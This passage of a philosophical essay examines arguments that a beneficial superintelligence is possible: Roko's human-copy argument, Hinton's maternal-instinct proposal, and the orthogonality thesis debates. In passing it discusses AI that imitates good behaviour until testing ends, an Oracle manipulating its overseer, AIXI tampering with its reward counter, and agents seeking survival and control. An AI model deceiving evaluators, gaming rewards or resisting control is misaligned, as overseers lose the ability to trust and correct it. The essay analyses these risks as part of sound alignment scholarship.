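We say that a chemist who refuses to make poison could still make it. A lookup table consists only of its rows, so if the row for poison is blank, the table could not have answered in any sense. If the exam has to cover essentially all cognitive tasks, including harmful ones, the table must contain the harmful answers and give them to the examiners. Its good behaviour then depends on having different rows for the examiners and for everyone else.

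How much the repaired proof establishes depends on the exam. If the examiners publish their 10,000 questions in advance, the table is small. At one megabyte per answer, it takes up ten gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. It is therefore consistent, physically possible, and buildable in the sense that somebody could type it. It might also do enormous good. But few people would call it a superintelligence, because its answers were prepared for questions known in advance.

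The examiners can prevent this by choosing their questions after the system is finished, from a range so wide that nobody could have prepared an answer to each. A table that passes still exists in mathematics, as before, but it would be too large to fit in the universe. The repaired proof therefore gives good reason to think that ability and benefit are consistent, at least for anyone who judges intelligence by performance alone. It does not show that the two are physically possible together. Showing that would require a reason to believe that a compact system can answer questions nobody prepared it for, with answers that do people good. The only known systems that come close are human brains.

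## The argument from copies of human beings

Roko's second argument for aligned superintelligence, in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, starts from human brains. It replaces the lookup table with machines that copy particular people.

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if someone exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a human. Roko thinks chatbots have already passed that test, so the argument uses a much harder one. It assumes that for any person H there could be a machine m(H) whose output no detector can tell from H's. The detector can be any combination of people and machines that does at most 10^35 floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. It compares many copies of H with many copies of m(H) over about a year, including when the copies are sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk.

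Roko then defines "friendly" or "aligned" AI in two ways:

- **Same outcomes:** the AI gives us exactly the outcomes, with the same probabilities, that we would have had under the present system of human government.
- **Same score as the best team:** the AI scores as well on a given utility function U as the best possible team of up to ten billion humans could, with roughly the resources that Earth has now.

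Roko argues that both kinds of friendly AI are possible if machines can pass the strong test. People who doubt that a superintelligence could be beneficial might still accept that machines can pass it, because that assumption is about brains and computers. Roko supports the assumption by arguing that the brain computes some function and that a different device could compute the same one. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, reports the physicist Richard Jones's argument that copying a brain is infeasible because the copy would have to simulate it down to its molecules. One commenter on Roko's post put the chance of a machine passing the strong test below one percent.

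Others had already suggested that a machine is good enough if it behaves like a person. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) treats value alignment as a special case of behaving indistinguishably from a human, because moral behaviour is part of human behaviour.

### Replacing everyone, one at a time

Roko imagines replacing the President of the United States with a copy that no detector can tell from the President. If the replacement made a detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell them apart, so it makes no detectable difference. Roko then replaces the next most powerful person, and so on until copies have replaced everyone who has any influence. The world should still follow the course it would have taken without the replacements. For the second definition, Roko starts with the best possible team and replaces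 its members in the same way.

Replacing people one at a time addresses the worry that copies might conspire. Suppose two copies behave normally among humans but plot together when they meet. By the time the second copy arrives, the first is part of the surrounding world, and so part of the detector. The first copy would treat the second differently from how it treated the human original, so the second would fail the test.

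Roko says that in practice nobody would have to be replaced, because the copies could receive information about the world and have robotic police and soldiers carry out their decisions. But this changes the experiment, since people who would obey a human judge might riot if a robot enforced the same judgment, and the outcomes would then no longer match.

### How small differences add up

"No detectable difference" doesn't mean no difference. Suppose each replacement can change the probability of any given event by at most ε. Let P₀(E) be the probability of event E in the present world, and Pₙ(E) its probability after n replacements. Then:

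|Pₙ(E) − P₀(E)| ≤ |P₁(E) − P₀(E)| + … + |Pₙ(E) − Pₙ₋₁(E)| ≤ n × ε

If ε is one part in ten billion and there are eight billion replacements, the total change can be as large as 0.8, so an event's probability could rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A team of ten billion would raise the limit to 1, which would allow any change in probability.

Copies made by one method could easily share a flaw, though their differences from the originals might instead cancel out, with some copies slightly kinder and others slightly crueller. Suppose no human would release a certain plague in a given year, and each copy has a one in ten billion chance of doing so. If eight billion copies act independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 55 percent. Someone who watched a thousand copies of one person for a year would almost certainly notice nothing wrong.

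Cryptographers use the same step-by-step reasoning, which they call a hybrid argument. To show that nobody can tell a scrambled message from random noise, for example, they set up a chain of intermediate cases between the two, show that each is hard to tell from the next, and add up the differences. Malkin and Kang (2014), in *Hybrid Arguments*, state that the sum stays small if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, such as the length of the key in bits, and each difference is negligible. A negligible difference is one that eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n.

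Suppose there are n³ steps, where n is the key length in bits, and each step makes a difference of at most 2^(−n). With a 128-bit key, that is about two million steps and a total difference of at most about 6 × 10^−33. If that total were too large, the cryptographer could reduce it by using a longer key. Roko's argument has billions of steps and no comparable way to reduce the total difference.

### What the detector's limit supplies

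*Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) defines a quantitative version of the idea. Two systems are (t, ε)-indistinguishable if, for any detector that runs for at most time t, the probability of a particular verdict differs by at most ε between the two systems. Roko's 10^35 FLOP is a value for t, since t limits how much computation the detector can do. Roko gives no value for ε, and "statistically discriminate" doesn't imply one, because what statistics can reveal depends on how many copies the detector compares.

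ε would have to be at most about 1.25 × 10^−12 to keep the total change below one percent with eight billion replacements. If the difference were a rare act that the original never commits, a detector would have to observe around 800 billion copies for a year to have a good chance of seeing it. Detecting a slight bias in an evenly balanced decision, such as which way to vote, would require vastly more copies.

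The value of t matters too. Reyzin proves that when a detector examines something through a surrounding system, that system's running time counts against the limit t. In Roko's argument, the surrounding system is the rest of the world. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, a rough guess, eight billion brains do about 2.5 × 10^32 in a year. The limit of 10^35 then covers about 400 years of human thought. A detector that replayed history a hundred times to compare outcomes would have only four years for each replay. In another version of *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, Roko sets the limit at 10^30, which covers only a day and a half.

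One commenter also worried that copies might be perfect substitutes individually but behave unexpectedly as a group, as a pile of sand can seem stable until one more grain makes it collapse. Roko answered that the copies would have the same range of behaviour as the originals, so the group would too, just as piles of sand from one well-mixed batch all fall within the same range. This is right if the match is exact, because there are then no differences to add up across eight billion copies. But passing the strong test means only that nobody can detect a mismatch. Differences too small to detect could still change how the group behaves, just as very slightly wetter sand may pass every inspection and still collapse at a different height.

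Assuming exact copies, or specifying a small enough ε, would repair the proof. Either assumption is stronger than Roko's and harder to defend by saying that the brain computes a function.

### A copy that waits

The commenter jimrandomh objected that a clever machine could imitate a human until the test was over and then pursue its own goals, just as Yudkowsky's borrower could return ten dollars and steal a billion. If someone passed an honesty test, got a job at a bank and then emptied the vault, it would be odd to say they had failed the test.

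Roko replied that a machine that later stops behaving like the person was never a copy in the required sense. On this view the strong test is a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, and not something anyone carries out. Another commenter thought this reduced the argument to "aligned AI = aligned AI". Roko disagreed, saying that a human might also kill you given the chance, and a true copy would do so with the same probability.

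Roko has a good answer to the charge of circularity. Whether m(H) behaves like H is a different question from whether H is good, and a faithful copy of a murderer would pass the test. But jimrandomh's objection still matters for anyone who wants to use such a machine. If no examination can confirm that a machine passes the strong test, the argument doesn't show that we can find a friendly AI.

As a partial solution, Roko suggested choosing the smallest model that imitates the person, on the grounds that a small model has no room for exotic behaviour. This would help if a model has to be larger to fake a person than to be like one, which Roko didn't show. Roko also admitted that it would be harder to refute someone who thinks true copies could exist but that no technique will ever produce them.

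### Are the copies a superintelligence?

An AI that meets Roko's first definition produces the outcomes that human government would have produced, so it doesn't have to do anything people couldn't have done themselves. Roko made the stronger claim about the second kind, writing that the best possible human team "is certainly vastly superhuman".

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one of his chapters. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* adds that it must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

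Eight billion copies of the people alive today, thinking at ordinary speed, aren't a collective superintelligence, because humanity as a whole is a current cognitive system and the copies wouldn't vastly outperform it. They would far surpass any single person, but so does a large company. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that groups are superhuman mainly at work that people can divide up. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But when Garry Kasparov played chess against "the World", a large group of people who voted on each move, Kasparov won.

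The best possible team has a stronger claim, because Roko allows it to include any human who could naturally exist. Ten billion people as able as the best scientists in history might leave present humanity far behind. But there is some evidence that adding scientists helps less than one might expect. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. Other commenters attributed this to earlier scientists having made the easy discoveries. If they are right, a brilliant team would also be left with the harder ones.

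Speed is the more promising route. An emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think as that brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain and so can write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom thinks that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology for the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) finds this an odd conclusion about intelligence that is merely faster. A fast thinker would also have to wait for some results, such as what a drug does to people over ten years.

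A fast copy fails the strong test, because anyone can tell that something answering a long letter in a thousandth of a second is not a person. So speed, which could make the copies superintelligent, also removes the reason to expect the world to go on as before. When a commenter worried that the copies might depart from human norms once they became superintelligent, Roko replied that they wouldn't become superintelligent, since their training would have finished. This reply answers the worry by giving up the claim that each copy is a superintelligence.

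We could try to save the argument by running a research team at high speed in a simulated laboratory and releasing only its finished reports. At a million times normal speed, the team would experience a year in about 32 seconds. Roko's test also covers a year, so if the laboratory is realistic enough, we can expect the copies to behave like the originals for that long. A thousand years is different, because the longest human life on record lasted 122. We could restart the team from the same starting point every simulated year and let each new team read its predecessors' notes. Nobody would then live longer than people are known to have lived, but no human team has ever inherited 900 years of its own notes.

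Copies of human beings give the best support to the claim that a superintelligence could be beneficial. We can measure their ability without asking whether they are beneficial, and we have evidence about how decent researchers use what they find. But that evidence comes from people whose colleagues and rivals think at the same speed as they do. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with no more than human abilities could overpower humanity if they had greater numbers and resources and coordinated against us. We don't know how well decent people would behave with that much power.

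### Better than what?

An AI that meets Roko's first definition leaves the world no better off than it would otherwise have been, so it isn't beneficial. For example, if human government is heading for a nuclear war, so are the copies. One commenter added that human organisations have many of the faults people fear in AI, such as corruption, aggression and dictators who resist correction, so the copies would only move the alignment problem elsewhere.

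Roko replied that what matters is being able to reach an outcome with AI that equals the outcome without it, and that nobody else had suggested a system that could do this. Roko also thought this would be a strong success by the standard of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. That is fair about survival, because Yudkowsky asks only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors", and a world without superintelligence presumably offers one. But he wants that chance from a system somebody can build, and he had already granted that aligned superintelligence is possible in principle.

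The second definition can yield a real benefit. The people who run the world now are one possible team, so the best team scores at least as well as they do, and better unless their performance is already perfect. If U measures what is good for people, copies of the best team would leave them better off. This conclusion depends both on the meaning of "friendly" and on our judgement that people could govern the world better than they do, which is hard to dispute.

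Roko anticipated the objection that even the best human team might not be very good, and replied that anyone who wants to stop AI is limiting humanity to human teams anyway. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a permanent ban, but like the lookup-table proof, it doesn't answer someone who doubts that superhuman abilities can be used well.

### People made more intelligent

Some people who think aligning a machine is too hard would rather make humans more intelligent, perhaps by altering their genes. They argue that people already care about one another, at least somewhat, and would continue to if nobody changed their brains too drastically. A machine trained to produce kind words may have nothing inside it that resembles kindness.

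Their critics reply that a person with an IQ of 300 would still have the ordinary human desire for status, so anyone who fears machines that are cleverer than people should fear this person too. Other critics argue that if human values would survive a great increase in intelligence, that is a reason to think a machine's values could too.

Many very intelligent people are kind, so great intelligence by human standards is compatible with caring about others. We have no observations beyond the human range. IQ scores compare people with one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one person in 10^40 would reach it, and only around 10^11 people have ever lived. The changes that raised someone's intelligence so much might also alter what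 they cared about, and we couldn't find out whether they would by studying ordinary clever people.

### Hinton's mother and baby

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, prefers a human example in which one mind is already far more capable than the other. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and that he wants developers to give it maternal instincts so that it protects us anyway. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He said that evolution did a lot to shape these instincts, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying.

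Babies do get their mothers out of bed at night, and most mothers look after their babies at great cost to themselves. This is enough to refute the claim that a more intelligent being never serves a less intelligent one. People who get up early to feed a cat may be another example. But "controlled" is too strong a word. A mother has her baby vaccinated even when it screams, so the baby is protected because she cares about it, not because it is in charge.

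Hinton then extends the example to superintelligent machines, but a mother is not a superintelligence, and her baby will probably be as intelligent as she is in twenty years. Evolution also gave her the instinct, and she has no easy way to remove it, while a machine that can rewrite itself might. Hinton's answer is that most superintelligent mothers wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die. This makes sense for a machine that already has the instinct, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their child. But someone would first have to give a machine the instinct, and according to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to do that. "Most" is also less reassuring for machines than for mothers, because a superintelligence without the instinct could endanger everyone, while a mother without it endangers her own children.

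## The argument that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Hinton's plan to give machines maternal instincts could work only if a superintelligence could have such an instinct. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*, implies that one could. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, there could be an agent at almost any point on the graph.

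The thesis covers kind goals as much as unkind ones. Arbital's reference page *Orthogonality Thesis* lists "It is possible to build a nice AI" among the important claims that depend on it. But people usually cite the thesis as a reason for fear, because it implies that a superintelligence could want nothing but paperclips and that nobody should count on a very intelligent machine to be kind.

The argument for a beneficial superintelligence then goes like this:

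1. A superintelligence is possible.
2. If a superintelligence is possible, then for nearly every final goal, a superintelligence with that goal is possible.
3. At least one beneficial goal is not an exception. An example is to halve the number of children who die, without making anyone poorer or less free.
4. A superintelligence with that goal could achieve it.
5. So a superintelligence could be beneficial.

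The argument needs step 3 because of the word "nearly" in step 2. We can divide by nearly every number, but not by zero, and a sceptic might say that beneficial goals are exceptions in the same way. However, the argument doesn't need the whole thesis. Someone might reject the thesis because they think no superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand, and still accept that one could look after children. A single exception refutes the thesis if it's meant to cover every goal, but exceptions block the argument only if they include every beneficial goal.

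### Which goals are exceptions

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the literal thesis is false and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient". An agent with that goal wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, for instance because it takes twenty years to check what its goal is each time.

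Arbital adds that the goal must be computationally tractable, meaning that an agent can work out how to pursue it with a feasible amount of computing. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would know how to start. But we would have no idea what to do if they offered to pay us for keeping the universe in a state whose full description gives zero when put through a scrambling function. A goal can also be impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

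We can try the same test on beneficial goals. If aliens paid for every child who reached the age of five, health ministries would buy vaccines and mosquito nets. This goal is short and doesn't mention anyone's intelligence, so it isn't one of Armstrong's exceptions. More ambitious goals may fail the test. "Build whatever most villagers prefer to every alternative" is impossible if the villagers' preferences go in a circle, as Ann's, Bob's and Cara's did. Perhaps nobody could compute what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection. The argument therefore works best for modest standards of benefit.

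A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a LessWrong post, objects that a mind with too simple a picture of the world can't hold some goals. That seems right, since a snail can't want to win an election. But the objection only counts against pairing complex goals with unintelligent agents, and the argument above depends only on which goals intelligent agents can have.

### Armstrong's three steps

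Armstrong defends the thesis first for ideal agents and agents that physics allows, then for human-level machines that people could build, and finally for superhuman ones.

His main ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes, giving more weight to shorter programs, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, however fast, because there is no general method for determining what every program will eventually do. But its procedure is the same whatever the reward is for, so it would pursue a reward for living children as skillfully as a reward for paperclips. Anyone who claims that all conceivable minds must end up with the same goal therefore has to explain why AIXI is not a counterexample.

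AIXI doesn't quite show that an ideal agent could have any goal, though. Arbital points out that AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could run in principle, can have goals only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal. The same is true of AIXI. If a counter in a hospital sends AIXI a reward for every living child, AIXI's goal is to receive the reward, and it might pursue that by looking after the children or by tampering with the counter.

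Armstrong next asks us to imagine an agent like AIXI, with impossibly large resources, that designs an AI to pursue some goal G and makes it small enough to exist in our world. He argues that although the designer can't exist, the AI it designs can, if the designer succeeds. The argument depends on that success, which unlimited resources don't guarantee. They wouldn't help the agent design a perpetual motion machine, for example, because no such machine is possible.

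Armstrong expects success because failure would have strange consequences. If no efficient agent could have goal G, then a human society with a million years and huge resources couldn't design one, and neither evolution nor any kind of training could produce one. Even a rich society that badly wanted G couldn't achieve it by its own efforts, since Armstrong counts the society as an agent too. This last consequence is the easiest to compare with experience. Governments and doctors set out to eradicate smallpox, and they did. Groups of people can evidently pursue a beneficial goal efficiently, but, as with Roko's teams, this doesn't show whether something far more capable than people could.

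For machines of human ability, Armstrong starts from the variety of human goals. Saints, serial killers, firefighters and accountants all have human brains, so if we could copy brains, we could build machines with any of their goals. He also suggests ways to give machines goals outside the human range, such as building a machine like a company, with one part that will do anything to avoid punishment and another that punishes it for missing some arbitrary target. Beneficial goals don't require a design like this, because some humans, such as firefighters, already have them.

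Armstrong's most useful argument about superhuman machines involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. We could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each of its options would lead to and then choose the one that is best for G. An Oracle connected to a copy of a conscientious doctor, for example, would form a superintelligence that wants to heal people, with its ability coming from the Oracle and its goal from the doctor. Any superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions, and Armstrong finds it hard to believe that only agents with certain goals could have this skill.

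The pair is limited because the doctor can ask only about treatments she thinks of, just as Conitzer's ants would never have asked about an antifungal, and she has to understand the answers. She would also be helpless if the Oracle had its own goal and used its answers to manipulate her. Armstrong accepts that his similar proposal, a committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does, would fail if the superintelligence were clever enough to trick any such committee. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

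### Is the thesis true by definition?

Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving one's goals, and Bostrom uses it in much the same way. On this definition, calling an agent intelligent implies nothing about its goals. The thesis may then look like another conclusion that follows only from how a word is defined.

A definition of intelligence that leaves out goals doesn't guarantee that every goal can go with high intelligence, because two properties can be incompatible even when neither definition mentions the other. For example, we can define "has three equal sides" without mentioning angles and "has a right angle" without mentioning the lengths of sides, but no flat triangle has both properties.

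Some designs guarantee that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. A satnav plans a route to a casino as well as it does to a hospital, because its route planner works with any address. Similarly, if an agent that maximises expected utility has its utility function as a separate component, we can replace that function with another. Armstrong calls the thesis "trivially true" for such agents, then considers others, such as neural networks, which may have no separate component for their goals. A homing pigeon navigates very well, but mostly towards home, and we can't enter a new destination as we can with a satnav.

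Arbital's page describes a weak form of the thesis, which requires only that for every goal, at least one possible agent has it. Some designs, such as a pigeon's brain, can still be unable to have every goal. The strong form adds that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at getting them as one that makes them for pay, and needn't be especially complicated or have any strange defects. According to the page, this should be true in practice and not by definition.

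The strong form of the thesis would be false if any mind intelligent enough to run a large factory would also notice that paperclips are pointless and lose interest in them. Anyone who wanted a devoted paperclip maker would then have to limit its intelligence so that it didn't notice. A person paid by aliens to make paperclips would not need this limit, because a salary is a good reason to make pointless things. Nothing in the meaning of "intelligence" rules out this possibility, so the thesis needs evidence.

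One of the page's arguments is that the number of possible minds is enormous. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and so that many chances for some mind to have a given goal. The page itself calls this argument very generic. A large number of candidates supports the claim only if nothing rules them all out. For example, there are also 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits, but none of them can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

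### Trivial, false or unintelligible

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on what it means. According to *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a reply on LessWrong, she considers it false if it is about how likely various combinations of intelligence and goals are. Read that way, the thesis is certainly doubtful, partly because companies choose which machines to build and hardly any want one devoted to sand.

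The thesis is presumably trivial if it means only that any goal can logically be paired with any level of intelligence. According to the LessWrong reply, people used to deny even this. A claim that everyone accepts makes a good premise, so triviality is an objection to the thesis as a forecast, not to its use here. Another complaint in the discussion is that a thesis without probabilities is useless, since we can't use it to estimate how likely a misaligned AI is to kill us. The possibility claim doesn't involve probabilities either.

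The charge that the thesis is unintelligible would be more serious, because the argument depends on "final goal" having a meaning. Armstrong admits that deciding whether something has goals is very tricky. He settles for an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens, ice cream is among its goals. This test works for simple cases, but it doesn't show whether making ice cream is the machine's final goal or only a way to please its owner.

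Much of the confusion comes from the name "orthogonality thesis". To a statistician, "orthogonal" suggests that two things are uncorrelated. People start with the claim that a strange pairing of intelligence and goals is possible, then infer that we can learn nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence, or that dangerous goals are likely. These three claims support different conclusions about whether a superintelligence can be beneficial.

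| Version | What it claims | What it implies about a beneficial superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form (Arbital) | For each tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it | One is possible if a beneficial goal is tractable |
| Strong form (Arbital) | An agent that wants something can be as good at getting it as one that is paid to | Caring about people need not make it less capable |
| Armstrong's version for machines that people build | If people can build a superintelligence at all, there is very little limit on its goals | People could probably build one with a beneficial goal |
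| No correlation | An agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals | High intelligence makes good goals neither more nor less likely |

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The argument from fear may contain a mistake that carries over to the argument for hope. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from fear like this:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
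- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, which means that it might wipe us out.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is the human kind to a greater degree and includes reflecting on one's goals. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. So the argument equivocates, like the one that uses two meanings of "end" to conclude that happiness is death. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but this doesn't fix the argument, because the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part.

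Müller and Cannon consider whether both premises could use the same meaning of "intelligence", and first try general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing and give it up. A machine that greatly exceeds us in nearly every domain should be able to do the same, so the thesis that any goal can go with any level of intelligence would need new arguments.

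Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is already superhuman at the game, but it threatens nobody because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare AlphaGo to a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, and the more dangerous system to a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

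Müller and Cannon imagine an improved program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a machine assume that it can conclude "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a program that can see that the power supply is relevant would never see that its choice of goal is relevant too.

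They consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. But then someone who warns of a risk means only that it is a risk by their own standards, and others may welcome it. The other is that a machine could recognise what is right without being motivated to do it. They think this assumption needs its own defence. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this form for existential risk. They add that they may be wrong, and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

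### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since people can, though how often it would do so is an open question. But it needs a standard to compare two goals, and its standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. It would keep its goal except in odd cases, such as when a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched.

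As for AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it will reject the idea because it is intelligent. It can also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the number of wins stays the same, the answer is no.

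Häggström seems right that a machine can look far beyond the board without questioning its goal. A good burglar thinks about alarms, neighbours, the weather and the price of silver, but may never think about whether he should burgle at all. This answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary.

Häggström's defence of fixed goals is weaker. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't find a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal was never simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He admits "a bit of circularity" in this, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. We could equally say that a man who gives up drinking never really wanted to drink, only to drink until he found something better. If every change of goal is taken to reveal a deeper goal, then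 final goals can't change, but only by definition.

Häggström also leaves open whether there are moral facts that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. If there are, most of his case fails. He doubts that there are, and thinks this doubt is enough to keep the risk well above zero.

### Does the argument for hope have the same flaw?

The argument for a beneficial superintelligence uses "intelligence" in the same two places, so it could equivocate in the same way, but this would weaken it less. If Häggström is right, "intelligence" can mean instrumental intelligence in both places, and the argument does not equivocate. If Müller and Cannon are right, a superintelligence that wants to save children may ask itself whether this is worth doing. People who ask themselves that question nearly always answer yes, so the kind of reflection that would stop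 a machine from wanting to make paperclips might well leave it caring about children.

Müller and Cannon mention that reflection might instead lead a superintelligence to conclude that human extinction is ethically best, a view they don't advocate but think has some arguments in its favour. But reflection would defeat the argument for hope only if it led every possible superintelligence away from every beneficial goal.

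Häggström relays Armstrong's suggestion to picture a machine's goal as a ball that rolls over a landscape as the machine reflects. The ball can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if every intelligent agent has to adopt the one true morality. There could also be a handful of resting places. The argument for hope works only if one of them is good for people and the machine's goal starts near enough to roll into it.

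The meaning of "beneficial" can also shift from having a good goal to producing a good result. Eighteenth-century doctors who bled their patients meant well but often harmed them. The instrumental definition can fairly be used to connect the two. A machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, and whose goal is to halve child deaths, will probably halve them if anyone can. Its goal comes from one premise and its ability from another, and neither premise assumes that the results are good.

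### The argument from natural selection

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible but argues that we should not expect one to last, because machines will compete. A machine that cares about paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants only to become more intelligent has neither burden. The essay argues that, over time, machines that value intelligence for its own sake will win.

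*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that an AI that doesn't waste effort on paperclips gets better at surviving and displaces the others. On this view, a goal given to an AI is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, and may last for a while but will eventually be lost.

If this is right, it counts against the goal of being kind as much as the goal of making paperclips. A machine that builds hospitals also has fewer resources left for growth. The 2026 essay states that its conclusion does not guarantee that the machines it describes would be compatible with humans.

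How fast the pressure works depends on how much growth a machine gives up. Suppose two machines start with equal resources. One grows by 10 percent a year. The other spends a twentieth of its growth on hospitals, so it grows by 9.5 percent. After fifty years, the second machine still has about 44 percent of the total. After a thousand years, it has about 1 percent. It could do a great deal of good over the fifty years in the earlier example of a standard. This assumes that its rival leaves it alone, which a ruthless rival might not.

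A machine with a stupid goal might also face no rivals, if it won once and then prevented anyone from competing with it. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that keeping permanent control is itself very hard and would reward further intelligence. But pressure to think hard is different from pressure to change what one wants. A paperclip maximiser might guard its position brilliantly for the sake of paperclips, and a kind machine could do the same for the sake of people.

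A commenter on the essay doubted that selection favours intelligence, because ants are very successful without much of it. The commenter suggested that simple programs that use few resources and copy themselves quickly might outcompete very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

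The author also lists observations that would count against the essay, such as capable AI models continuing to pursue exactly what they learned in training while their picture of the world changes, or rigid agents with narrow goals beating agents devoted to intelligence. These observations concern what tends to happen. The argument for hope needs the weak form of the thesis, which is about what could happen and which the author concedes.

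### From a possible goal to a machine that has it

Even if a superintelligence could have a beneficial goal, somebody would have to describe it. A machine could achieve a goal that sounds beneficial, such as "as few child deaths as possible", by making sure that no more children were born. Adding "without reducing the number of births" would rule that out but still allow other unpleasant methods, such as locking every child in a padded room. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Armstrong warns that programmers may give a machine exactly the goals they intended and realise only later that they wanted something else.

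People could describe a goal correctly and still fail to give it to a superintelligence. If they train the machine rather than program it, there may be no place to enter the goal. If intelligence puts hardly any limit on goals, as the thesis claims, a mistake in training could leave the machine with almost any other goal, and becoming more intelligent wouldn't correct it.

A machine can also have a goal it cannot achieve. Armstrong notes in passing that an agent could even have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic law of logic from within logic.

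So the thesis supports the claim that the concept of a beneficial superintelligence is consistent. Armstrong's arguments give some reason to think that physics allows one and that people could build one. Finding one is harder because a machine with some other goal could behave well until the test was over, as jimrandomh objected about Roko's copies.

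## The argument that greater intelligence brings goodness with it

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be kind, cruel, or concerned only with paperclips. Some people disagree and argue that a machine far more intelligent than us would also be good, either because it would understand what we want or because it would see what is right.

The conclusion that greater intelligence brings goodness with it is much stronger than the claim that a superintelligence can be beneficial, as long as a superintelligence is possible at all. One version of the argument depends on what the word "intelligent" means, and the other depends on claims about morality and motivation that might turn out to be true.

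### Too clever to misunderstand us

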